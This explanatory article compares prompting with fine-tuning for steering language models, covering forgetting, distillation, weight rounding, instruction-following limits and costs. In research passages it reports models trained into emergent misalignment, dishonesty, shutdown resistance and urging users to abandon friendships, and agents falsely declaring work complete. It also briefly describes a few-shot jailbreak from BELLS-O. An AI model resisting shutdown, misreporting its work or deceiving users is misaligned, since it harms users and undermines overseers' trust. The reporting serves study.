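L_CE is the usual cross-entropy on the new examples, and the sum covers the tokens of some ordinary text. The sum penalizes differences between the fine-tuned model p_θ's predictions for that text and those of the original model p₀, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) uses 100 random sentences for each update, from a pool of 10,000 taken from Wikipedia and books. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation, which protected known facts, is a related penalty.

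A simpler method, replay, mixes old or general examples into the new data. If an update damages an old skill, the loss on the old examples rises and later updates repair the damage. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) caps the number of old examples at a fixed share of the new dataset's size. With a 10% cap, for example, 20,000 new examples would be mixed with at most 2,000 old ones.

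Both remedies have practical drawbacks. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that penalties can require more storage and computation, and that replay may need data the developer doesn't have. A company that fine-tunes someone else's chatbot rarely has the original training set and has to substitute public data. It is harder to say how much adding public data helps a chatbot, but a developer could find out for a particular model by training one version with that data and one without.

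### Traits that spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also became misaligned on prompts unrelated to programming. They called this effect emergent misalignment. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) mentions other cases. Training on outdated bird names made a model act as if it lived in the 19th century, and training on a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

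Researchers had only dozens of such datasets, found by accident or built by hand, so this team automated the search. Its software looked for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking prompts and answers that would bring out one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Several search methods proposed datasets, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3 1.7B on them to see how often the behaviour appeared. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still passed when a stronger model judged the answers. One of these datasets contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

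The search used only the small Qwen model, but 72% of the datasets also made the behaviour more common in all five other models tested. The effects were hard to predict. Twenty-one machine-learning researchers read samples from the datasets and tried to pick a behaviour that the data caused. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets in that test caused.

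These figures don't show how often ordinary training data has such effects, because the search selected datasets that had them. Many of the increases were modest, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again. But the team used LoRA and only about 150 examples each time, so neither LoRA nor a small dataset is enough to prevent the problem.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) show one way two behaviours can become linked in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained Qwen3.5 9B and gpt-oss-20B on documents about invented characters, mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. Training on the documents alone didn't make the models do either. But after fine-tuning on 1,000 answers in the rubber-duck style, the models also began urging users to let their friendships fade.

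Across three characters, the behaviour the researchers hadn't trained appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. It didn't appear in models trained without the documents. The links could also form chains. When the researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky, training on the rubber-duck style alone led Qwen to recommend whisky in 64% of its answers.

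Ordinary text probably links behaviours less tightly than these documents did. One character loves owls and acacia trees, and the instructions for writing the documents included a rule that anyone who prefers another animal also prefers another tree. This may help explain why training the model to prefer cats or eagles led it to express a love of acacias in at most 9% of answers on average.

A developer who switches from fine-tuning to prompting can still get an unwanted behaviour if earlier training has linked it to the requested one. When Hahm and colleagues used a system prompt to ask the document-trained Qwen for one behaviour, the linked behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model.

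The researchers used unlearning to stop the unwanted behaviour from appearing alongside the wanted one. They first lowered the probability of 1,000 example answers that showed the unwanted behaviour. When they then trained the wanted behaviour, the unwanted one stayed at 0%. This only works if the developer already knows what to remove. Comparing the original and fine-tuned models on a wide range of unrelated prompts may reveal unwanted changes.

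### Training a prompt into the weights

Context distillation combines prompting and fine-tuning. A developer prompts the model, collects its answers, and trains it to give them without the prompt. To make a model sound disgusted, the developer would put an instruction to sound disgusted before the question "What is the capital of France?", then train the model on the disgusted answer paired with the question alone. In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the "teacher" and the "student" start as the same model and differ only in the text they are given.

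The saving grows with use. A 1,000-token system prompt adds a billion input tokens over a million requests. A distilled model doesn't need those tokens, can respond faster, and has no system prompt in its input for a user to extract.

In ordinary context distillation, the student learns from the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write each answer without the prompt. At every token, they then compare its probabilities with those of a teacher that does see the prompt. The loss is the average divergence:

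L = average of D(p_student(next token | question, answer so far) ‖ p_teacher(next token | prompt, question, answer so far))

They tested this with a system prompt for answering medical questions.

| Medical accuracy | No prompt | With prompt | Ordinary distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
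| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |

The distilled models did better than the prompted models they were trained to imitate. But only the distilled models were trained on questions from the same dataset, so the comparison doesn't show that training a prompt's effect into the weights works better than putting the prompt in the input.

On-policy distillation also caused less forgetting. When the researchers used it to distill a safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model into a 3-billion-parameter one, the smaller model's accuracy on medical questions stayed near its original level, about four points higher than with ordinary distillation.

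Distillation also copies the faults of the prompted answers. If an instruction to sound sad makes the teacher say it doesn't know the formula for table salt, the student learns to say so without the instruction. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student can average out a teacher's random errors but learns its systematic ones. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports inherited biases and failures in models that handle both images and text, and *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes students that pick up a teacher's overconfidence and state falsehoods. These findings come from other kinds of distillation, but a prompted teacher's habits should carry over too.

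With ordinary context distillation, a developer can read the teacher's answers and delete the bad ones before training, but the on-policy version has no fixed set of teacher answers to check.

A distilled model may also do worse if the prompt is put back. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this in 8 of 14 combinations of model and task. The training loss covers only the model's answers without the prompt, so its behaviour with the prompt can drift. Penalising differences between the model's behaviour with and without the prompt reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong with the prompt restored by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Developers who don't add this penalty should remove the old prompt from live requests, or test the model with and without it.

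### Small updates can vanish before release

A small update is less likely to disturb other skills, but it can disappear when the developer saves the model. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) encountered this problem with NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5 in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*. They wanted the model to make fewer mistakes in long coding tasks, such as repeating a failed step or declaring unfinished work complete, without changing how it reasons.

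They trained a LoRA update on successful runs by a stronger model. The usual loss covered only action tokens, such as commands and the marker that ends a turn, which made up less than 6% of the text. The reasoning tokens had a drift penalty instead. For a single run, the loss is

L = −(average log-probability of the action tokens) + β × (e^R − R − 1)

where R is the average difference between the original and trained models' log-probabilities on the reasoning tokens. With β at 100, as in the paper, an R of 0.1 adds 0.52 to the loss, while an R of 0.003 adds only 0.0005. In practice the penalty made up less than 0.5% of the loss. The authors think the reasoning stayed much the same mainly because the update was small and the likelihood loss never covered reasoning tokens.

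Developers often merge a LoRA update into the model's weights and save the result in the original number format. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next value above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to a weight of 1 leaves it at 1 after rounding. In one such update, the typical change was 1.5% of the gap between adjacent BF16 values. Merging in BF16 lost 66% of the update's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Merging into NVIDIA's low-precision release, which stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits, lost 93% of the norm and left the 4-bit weights unchanged.

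To fix this, they rounded the merged weights at every training step, so that the loss applied to the weights users would run. The table compares this method with ordinary LoRA, trained on the same data and with the same loss, on two benchmarks of coding and computer tasks.

| Nemotron-3.5 in BF16 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Original, NVIDIA's scores | 60.7 | 71.1 |
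| Original, Abacus.AI's own runs | 63.3 | – |
| Ordinary LoRA, after merging | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| LoRA trained with rounding | 69.1 | 72.3 |

Both LoRA versions kept about 34% of their update's norm, but only one was trained with the rounding in place. The paper's headline gain of 8.4 points on Terminal-Bench is measured against NVIDIA's score for the original model. The gain is 5.8 points when measured against the authors' own runs of that model.

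The authors work for Abacus.AI, which released the fine-tuned models. The company also develops and runs LiveBench, one of the benchmarks in the paper, and some of the training data came from retired LiveBench questions. On six tests of general ability, neither release lost more than 0.8 points, although the low-precision one lost 3.1 points on LiveBench's research tasks. Both LoRA versions in the table used the action-only loss, so comparing them can't show how much that loss protected the model's other skills.

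The merged ordinary LoRA model loaded and ran without an error message, so a developer who had tested only the unmerged version could have missed the problem. Keeping the update separate isn't necessarily safer. On a smaller model from the same family, Sandha and colleagues found that the separate update had only 0.4 to 0.5 times its intended strength. With an earlier update for the large model, the serving software silently skipped 80 of the update's 232 parts.

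## What does prompting cost, and where does it fail?

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't erase a skill or be lost when the weights are rounded. But its effect depends on the details of its wording and layout, and often weakens as instructions accumulate or a conversation gets longer. The model also has to process the whole prompt with every request. Newer models handle these problems much better than those of 2023, though they still often break at least one rule when given a handful of demanding ones.

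### Wording and format

A model computes its probabilities from the exact tokens in its input, so replacing a dash with a colon can change the answer even if a person would read both prompts the same way. In the best-known early result, from 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only superficial features such as spacing, separators and capital letters, and accuracy moved by up to 76 points on some models (Eliav, 2026, *Prompt Design at Scale*).

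The gpt-3.5-turbo model was still sensitive to prompt layout. Sahler and Jentzsch got an emotion score of 0.738 with their plain instruction, but the score fell to between 0.527 and 0.700 when they marked off the question with hashtags, XML tags or triple quotes, as prompting guides recommend.

Eliav measured the effect on five later models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by writing the same rules as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. The share of rules followed usually differed by about two percentage points or less between markdown and plain text, and neither format was consistently better. With 80 rules, Gemini 3.5 Flash's share was 10.7 points lower with prose and 15.0 points lower with a table than with plain text, often because it returned a fragment of its own rule-checking instead of the essay. The other four models stayed within 2.5 points of their plain-text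 results.

In four of the five models, the placement of the rules affected compliance more than their format did. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points in Claude Haiku and lowered it by 8.7 points in Gemini Flash. A placement that works for one model may therefore lower compliance in another.

Rewording a prompt seems to lower larger models' scores only slightly. As a control in their study of long conversations, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split instructions into short pieces and joined them into a bulleted list. The 15 models they tested kept 95.1% of their original scores on average, though three of the smaller ones kept only about 86% to 92%.

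Judging by these figures, the problem seems to have shrunk a lot, but they aren't directly comparable with the 76-point swing, which was the largest found. The newer figures mostly compare averages over a few sensible formats. Someone who searched as hard for a bad format today might find larger swings.

The results of few-shot prompting also depend on the examples, and poor ones can be worse than none. When Sahler and Jentzsch used random lines from an emotion-recognition dataset as examples, the emotion score dropped to 0.533. The order of the examples made almost no difference in their tests, although earlier research they cite had found models highly sensitive to it. Eliav didn't vary examples, so the newer results don't settle whether order still matters.

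### Why easy rules become hard together

Suppose a system prompt contains 20 instructions and the model follows each one 98% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it follows all of them is

0.98²⁰ = 0.67

One answer in three therefore breaks at least one rule. If the model followed each rule 95% of the time, only 36% of answers would follow all 20, and at 99.5% about 90% would.

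Real instructions differ widely in difficulty. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) lists GPT-4o's success rates for single instructions: 100% for avoiding commas, 95% for avoiding certain words, 88% for the right number of bullet points and 73% for the right number of sentences. If success on the last three were independent, the model would follow all three in 61% of answers.

Eliav's experiment shows how quickly models lose the ability to follow all their instructions at once as more are added. Each model wrote a short essay under five fixed rules, such as an exact number of paragraphs, plus a growing list of words to include or avoid.

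| Essays that followed every rule | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |

This fall is larger than a constant failure rate per rule would produce. If the rules were independent, Sonnet's results would imply a success rate of 99.4% per rule with 10 rules but only 96.5% with 40. Sonnet followed each rule less reliably as more were added, even though the added rules were generally easier than the five fixed ones.

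### Why instructions aren't independent

Some instructions contradict each other. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, drew random sets from 22 rules and checked the answers automatically. With one rule, each of the three models they tested complied about 96% of the time. With 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of the rules on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed 43%, and GPT-5-mini followed 20%.

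Part of that fall was unavoidable because some instructions in the sets were incompatible. An instruction to output valid JSON, a rigid data format, conflicted with nine of the others. In one test with eight instructions, GPT-5-mini produced the JSON and so broke four others, including those requiring a markdown heading and a closing summary line. It might have followed all four by ignoring the JSON instruction. The output contains no warning to the developer when this happens.

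Other pairs of instructions were compatible, but the models rarely followed both. For example, they never managed "exactly five bullets" along with a section on assumptions. Anand and Chattaraj put the share of such pairs at about 12%, though their confidence interval runs from 4.6% to 11.6%. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, also found that growing conflict between instructions helps explain why compliance falls.

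Rules can also fail together because they depend on the same feature of the answer. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on combinations of up to 12 rules, after removing combinations that no answer could satisfy. An answer with the wrong number of sentences failed every rule that depended on the sentence count. Otherwise, failures were nearly independent, so once a developer has removed contradictory rules, multiplying the success rates of the individual rules gives a reasonable first estimate of how often a model will follow them all.

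However, the rates have to come from the specific model and rules being used. With eight rules, Vasileva's models followed each rule 40.7% of the time on average. Raising that figure to the eighth power predicts that fewer than one answer in 1,000 would follow all eight rules, but 5.7% did. Much of the gap probably comes from averaging strong and weak models. If one model follows each rule 90% of the time and another 10%, their average is 50%, which predicts that 0.4% of answers would follow all eight. But the stronger model alone would follow all eight in 43% of its answers, so the true average would be about 22%.

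### How many instructions are too many?

Where prompting fails depends far more on the kind of instruction than on the number of instructions. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test that asks for a business report containing between 10 and 500 given words. The best of 20 models included 68% of the words when asked for 500. Most errors were missing words rather than near misses such as "accountable" for "accountability". Models were most likely to favour words near the top of the list when it contained around 150 to 200 words. With more than 300, they missed words more evenly throughout the list, so putting the important ones first helped less.

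Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) reports that newer models included all 500 words in the same test a year later. On longer lists, GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began dropping words at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, takes the result as evidence that developers can now write very long instruction files.

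That conclusion is too strong for other kinds of instructions. In Vasileva's tests, the same GPT-5.5 followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once a prompt had seven rules, and 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. One sample prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs and no letter "e". A model can satisfy some rules by including a required word once, but it has to keep to a word count or avoid a banned letter throughout the answer. With each added rule, reliability fell about twice as fast for rules about structure, such as word and sentence counts, as for rules about particular words and letters.

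How often rules apply also affects how many a model can follow. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) tests GPT-4o mini on rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model could follow about 37 rules with 95% of the replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word needed replacing. A follow-up on seven models, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), finds that compliance falls towards the end of both the answer and the list of rules. Checking only the opening paragraphs of an answer could therefore miss many failures.

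Rewriting the instructions can recover some of the loss in weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude group related rules, merge duplicates and state which rule takes priority in a conflict. Across sets of 8 to 20 rules, this raised compliance by 11.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 3.3 for Gemini, but made no clear difference to Sonnet. Vasileva found that asking a model to plan first didn't help. Generating five answers and keeping any that passed every check let a model handle only one or two more rules, and this method works only when software can check the rules.

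### Long prompts and fading instructions

Each attention layer in a model divides a fixed total of attention among the tokens in the text. The share that token i receives is

a_i = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

where s_i measures how well token i matches what the current token is looking for, and the sum covers all tokens up to that point. If all scores were equal, a 500-token system prompt would get half the attention in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a text of 50,000. Even if each of its tokens carried 20 times the weight of any other, its share would fall from 95% to 17%. Real attention is much more selective than this, and a small share can be enough, but the arithmetic shows why instructions may lose influence as text accumulates.

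Eliav tested recall by filling prompts with invented facts about thousands of fictional places, guilds and creatures. All five models were nearly perfect up to a nominal 64,000 tokens. At 128,000, Claude Haiku answered 38% of questions correctly when the facts were in plain text, but 82% to 87% in the other formats. At 512,000, Claude Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, at 87%, compared with 67% for markdown or prose.

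Most of the errors weren't inventions, and none of the 5,760 answers to questions about missing facts contained a made-up one. But when a question contained a false premise, Sonnet declined to answer 79% of the time with the longest prompt, up from 15% with the shortest. An overlong prompt can thus make a model less useful without making it state falsehoods, at least when the facts are simple and fictional.

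The best-known result on instructions fading during a conversation is now old. Kenneth Li and colleagues found significant drift from the system prompt within eight rounds in a 2024 experiment, and suggested that declining attention was one cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026). The experiment had Llama 2 70B talk to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026).

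Newer work still finds drift. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with a prompted persona gradually came to resemble the same models without one, though their scores on a separate test of following instructions mostly showed no significant change. The drift fits the earlier finding that prompted personas are easier to talk out of character than trained ones.

How far a model drifts from its usual character also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B, with no system prompt, over conversations of up to 15 turns. The model stayed close to its usual assistant character when discussing code or writing, but moved further from it when discussing therapy or philosophy. A developer of a counselling chatbot would therefore learn little about drift from a long test on programming questions.

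Laban and Hayashi instead studied conversations in which the user gives the task itself in pieces. In one of their maths problems, the model has to work out how long it takes to make 60 snowballs, and the user reveals the rate of production, the target and the rate of melting in separate messages. Across six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received everything at once. The best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models often answered before they had all the facts and then built on their mistakes.

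Repeating the earlier messages only partly restored performance. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0% with the full instruction and 59.1% when it was split across messages. Restating everything so far at each turn raised the score to 65.3%, and a single recap at the end raised it to 76.6%. Joining the pieces into one fresh prompt gave 90.9%, so a user whose chat has gone wrong will usually get better results by starting again with the complete request. The experiment used simulated users and models from 2025 or earlier, and it did not test how long a complete system prompt keeps its influence.

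### When examples teach too much

A few-shot prompt doesn't specify which features of the examples to copy. If six sample answers are all angry, 20 words long and full of emojis, the model may copy the length and the emojis as readily as the anger. Sahler and Jentzsch's chatbot started using hashtags this way. They didn't test whether it also copied opinions, but if every sample review in a prompt praises the product, a model could plausibly produce more praise.

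Contrast between examples may help. Sahler and Jentzsch's best prompt had six examples, one for each emotion. When they replaced these with five examples of only the requested emotion, the emotion score fell from 0.785 to 0.725. Examples of all six emotions show that the tone changes with the instruction. The second prompt also had one fewer example, which may have contributed to the drop. Still, a developer can apply the same idea to other features by varying the examples' length, opening words and opinions while keeping only the wanted feature constant.

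Attackers exploit this kind of imitation. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, include a technique that puts several harmless questions with helpful answers before a harmful question, so that the model continues the pattern of helping. They tested whether safety filters could detect such prompts, but not how often the prompts worked.

### When a longer prompt gives a worse answer

The same researchers compared three prompts for sorting 1,400 requests into harmful and harmless. The minimal prompt asked only for a 1 or a 0. A longer one described the model as a content moderation system and asked whether answering would violate usage policies. The longest added a list of 11 categories of harm.

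| Accuracy | Minimal | Longer | With categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.2 flagged no harmless requests with either of the first two prompts. Its only errors were harmful requests that it let through, about 85 with the minimal prompt and about 195 with the longer one. Waibl and colleagues suggest that longer prompts may lead a model to over-reason and invent edge cases, but they didn't test this.

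Prompt length is probably only part of the explanation. GPT-5.2 did better with the longest prompt than with the middle one, and Claude improved by ten points with either longer prompt. Asking about usage policies also differs slightly from asking about harm. These were single runs, so some of the smaller differences could be noise. The safest conclusion is that developers should test a short prompt before assuming that more detail will help.

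Other tests show clearer signs of over-reasoning. When Sahler and Jentzsch asked their chatbot to explain how its answer expressed the emotion, the emotion score fell from 0.739 to 0.533. In Arize's tests that required more than 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire output allowance on reasoning and produced little or no report.

### Tokens, delay and prompt caching

The format of a prompt affects its running cost. Compared with plain text, Eliav's facts took 22% more tokens in prose, 26% more in markdown and 37% more in a table.

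Prompt caching avoids much of the work of reprocessing the same text with every request. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which is used to calculate the score s_i for later tokens, and a value, which holds the information passed to them. Both depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with exactly the same tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are the same, so the server can store them after the first request and load them for the next.

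Computation from an earlier request can be reused only up to the first token that differs. If a prompt opens with the current time or the user's name, almost all of it has to be processed again whenever that detail changes. More can be reused when fixed instructions and examples come first, followed by retrieved documents and the user's question. In a chat, adding a reminder at the end leaves the earlier text reusable, but editing the system prompt means recomputing everything after the edit.

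Suppose each request has 2,000 fixed tokens and 200 new ones, the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, and 90% of requests find the fixed part in the cache. On average, the fixed part then costs as much as 2,000 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1) = 380 full-price tokens. This brings the average request down from 2,200 full-price tokens to 580, a saving of 74%. Discounts vary, and some providers charge extra for storing the text. Caches also expire, so an application with few users may save much less.

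Caching also shortens the wait for the first word of the answer, but it can't shorten the answer or the reasoning before it. In the IFScale tests, o4-mini took 12 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 436 seconds with 250, while GPT-4o never took more than about 13 seconds, however many words were required. Caching doesn't make instructions easier to follow either, because the model still divides its attention over every cached token.

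## How should someone choose between them?

Most developers should start with a prompt and fine-tune only if a test shows a problem that prompting can't fix. A bad prompt takes a minute to change, but a bad training run is harder to correct, and the damage may go unnoticed for weeks. Google Cloud, which sells fine-tuning, similarly advises developers to find the best prompt first, then fine-tune if the model still makes recurring errors.

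### Set the limits first

Suppose a travel company wants its support chatbot to sound friendly. Before writing a prompt, it should decide how friendly the replies must be and which losses it won't accept. It might require that readers find at least 90% of replies friendly, and that false statements about refunds rise by no more than one percentage point. If it sets these limits after seeing the results, it will be tempted to excuse the faults of the version it prefers.

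The right limits depend on the product. A tool that suggests plots for novels is still useful if it gets a date wrong, but not if it suggests the same plot ten times. For a refund chatbot, a wrong date is more serious than repetition. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* warns that a general "helpfulness" score can be high and still miss the failure that users run into.

Test questions should come from real conversations where possible, and none should closely resemble a training example. The company should use half of them to choose among prompts and training settings, and keep the other half for the final comparison. Otherwise the best of twenty attempts will look better than it is.

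### From an instruction to fine-tuning

A short, plain instruction is the easiest thing to try. If the tone is still wrong, a few examples may fix it, as long as they vary in everything except tone.

If the replies are friendly but false, the developer can paste the correct policy into the prompt by hand. If the model then answers correctly, it was missing the fact, and retrieval is worth building. If it still answers wrongly, the problem is how it reads or reasons, and retrieval won't help much.

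The developer reruns the test after each change and stops once the results are within the limits. Any remaining problem should be specific enough to describe, such as "one reply in eight reverts to stiff official prose". Fine-tuning suits that kind of problem because example replies can show what the instruction failed to convey. It is much less suited to a problem like "the chatbot doesn't know our new routes", because training on unfamiliar facts can make a model less accurate elsewhere.

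If a prompt passes every test but is too long or too slow, context distillation is an option. It trains the prompt's effect into the model's weights.

For a first attempt, Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples and the default training settings. The examples should look like live requests, including any instructions that will still accompany them. Google Cloud also warns that forcing a tuned Gemini model to respond in a fixed structure can lower output quality, because tuning doesn't apply that constraint.

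### What to test

The same test should cover the original model, the best prompt and the fine-tuned model.

| What to measure | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Readers rate replies without knowing which version wrote them. A model judge can rate the rest if it agrees with the readers |
| Repetition | Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 on the first 100 words of each reply, plus a search of the full reply for repeated passages |
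| Diversity | Ten replies to each of 50 prompts, at the temperature the product will use |
| Accuracy | Separate counts of correct answers, refusals and false answers |
| Other skills | Tasks that the change shouldn't affect, such as arithmetic, summarising or refusing harmful requests |
| Emotional or mistaken users | The same questions with a sad remark, a false belief or both |

Cutting replies to 100 words makes Distinct-n scores comparable but removes any loop that starts later, so the developer has to search the full replies for repeated passages. If most replies are shorter than 100 words, the developer can use the same lower cut-off for every version.

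The test should include questions from emotional and mistaken users, because accuracy in the warmth study fell most when a sad user stated a false belief. The travel company could ask "Can I cancel this fare within 48 hours?" when the real limit is 24. It could then ask again as a customer whose father has just died and who is sure the limit is 48. If the model gives the correct limit only the first time, it has a fault that ordinary questions won't reveal.

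### Comparing equal amounts of friendliness

A single prompt and a single fine-tuned model will rarely be equally friendly, so the developer can test several prompts of different strengths and several copies of the model saved during training. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Version | Friendliness, out of 5 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prompt | 3.0 | 5% |
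| Medium prompt | 3.6 | 6% |
| Strong prompt | 4.1 | 9% |
| One epoch of training | 3.4 | 6% |
| Two epochs | 3.9 | 7% |
| Three epochs | 4.3 | 11% |

At their strongest, training gives 11% wrong answers and prompting gives 9%, but the model trained for three epochs is also friendlier. At a friendliness of 3.9, prompting would give 7.8% wrong answers, estimated from a straight line between the medium and strong prompts, compared with 7% after two epochs of training. That difference of 0.8 points is far too small for most tests to confirm, so the company could reasonably choose whichever version is cheaper.

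### How many questions?

Small tests miss harmful changes surprisingly often. The number of questions each version needs is roughly

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Setting z_α to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise in errors from 5% to 10%,

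n = 2.8² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05² = 431

so the test needs about 430 independent questions per version. With only 100 questions per version, the chance of detecting the same rise is about 27%. Detecting a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 2,200.

Giving both versions the same questions can reduce the number needed, because differences in question difficulty affect both versions and cancel out. Suppose fine-tuning makes 6% of answers go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, so the error rate again rises by five points. About 220 shared questions are then enough to detect the rise, if the analysis compares the two versions question by question. Sharing questions doesn't reduce the number needed if the two versions' errors are unrelated.

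Asking each question several times adds less information than asking the same number of independent questions. If the results of five answers to one question have a correlation of 0.5, they carry as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent answers. Matching 430 independent questions would then take 258 questions asked five times each, or 1,290 answers.

A test that finds no rare but serious failures is weaker evidence of safety than people expect. If a model gives dangerous advice in 3% of its answers, there is still about a 5% chance that 100 answers will contain none. Replies to emotional users also need their own full-sized test, since 20 sad messages among 430 can barely change the average.

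### When does training pay for itself?

Fine-tuning can save money on every call by removing a long prompt. The number of calls it takes to recover the investment is

N = (training + data + extra testing) / (cost per call with the prompt − cost per call after training)

Suppose the travel company uses Gemini 3.5 Flash with 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions and examples. Users' messages and the model's replies average 200 tokens each. The company trains for three epochs on 500 examples of 400 tokens each, or 600,000 tokens in total. Google Cloud charges $10 per million training tokens for this model, so the training costs $6. Writing and checking the examples might cost $2,000 and the extra testing $1,000, for a total of $3,006.

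Input costs $1.50 per million tokens, or $0.15 if cached, and output costs $9. A tuned model costs the same per token as the original on Google's global service. Keeping processing in a particular region adds 10% to the ordinary price, and a tuned model there costs 1.5 times as much as an untuned one. The table assumes that the fine-tuned model needs none of the 2,000 fixed tokens.

| Service | Caching | Saving per call | Calls to break even |
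|---|---|---|---|
| Global | None | $0.0030 | 1.0 million |
| Global | 90% of requests | $0.0006 | 5.3 million |
| Regional | None | $0.0021 | 1.4 million |
| Regional | 90% of requests | −$0.0005 | Never |

At 10,000 calls a day, the company would break even after about 100 days without caching and nearly a year and a half with it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* page lists a retirement date of 19 May 2027 or later, so with caching the model might be retired before the company recovers its investment.

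At OpenAI's current prices, fine-tuning a model to avoid a long prompt doesn't save money. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs $0.80 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens, while GPT-6 Luna, a much newer model, costs $0.10 and $0.50. Luna with the full 2,000-token prompt costs $0.00032 per call, even without caching, while the fine-tuned model with no prompt costs $0.0008.

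Training can save more when it lets a small model replace a big one. With 90% caching, the same prompt on Gemini 4 Neon costs about $0.0045 per call, while a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite without the prompt costs about $0.0006. If the small model passes the test, the company would break even after about 770,000 calls.

Mistakes can easily cost more than tokens. If each false answer costs $5 in staff time, one extra false answer in every 1,000 calls adds $0.005 per call, more than any saving in the table. If training prevents one false answer in every 1,000 calls, it could pay for itself even if it saved nothing on tokens.

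### A classifier at Airbnb

Fine-tuning works best on tasks like high-volume sorting. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha, 2026) describes a model that Airbnb uses to catch content that breaks its rules on pricing and payments. The model scores thousands of items a minute and has only 200 milliseconds for each, because it runs before the content is published.

Fine-tuning Gemma 4 E2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion effective parameters, on hundreds of thousands of examples raised its F1 score from 0.563 to 0.902 on 10,000 new ones. That was about level with the best commercial models tested. The fine-tuned model typically answered in 35 milliseconds, whereas GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 took about 900.

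Those results used a prompt of about 400 words. A 2,700-word prompt with worked examples and common false alarms raised the commercial text-generating models' scores by one to three points, which made the best of them roughly equal to the fine-tuned model. It also added 20% to 40% to the cost of running the frontier models. The models fast enough for the job improved only a little and still scored well below the fine-tuned model.

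At Airbnb's volume, the frontier models cost about 100 times as much as renting the one graphics processor that runs the small model. Below roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute, the commercial models are cheaper, because the processor costs the same even when idle. Thirty requests a minute is about 1.3 million a month, so a small company may never reach that level.

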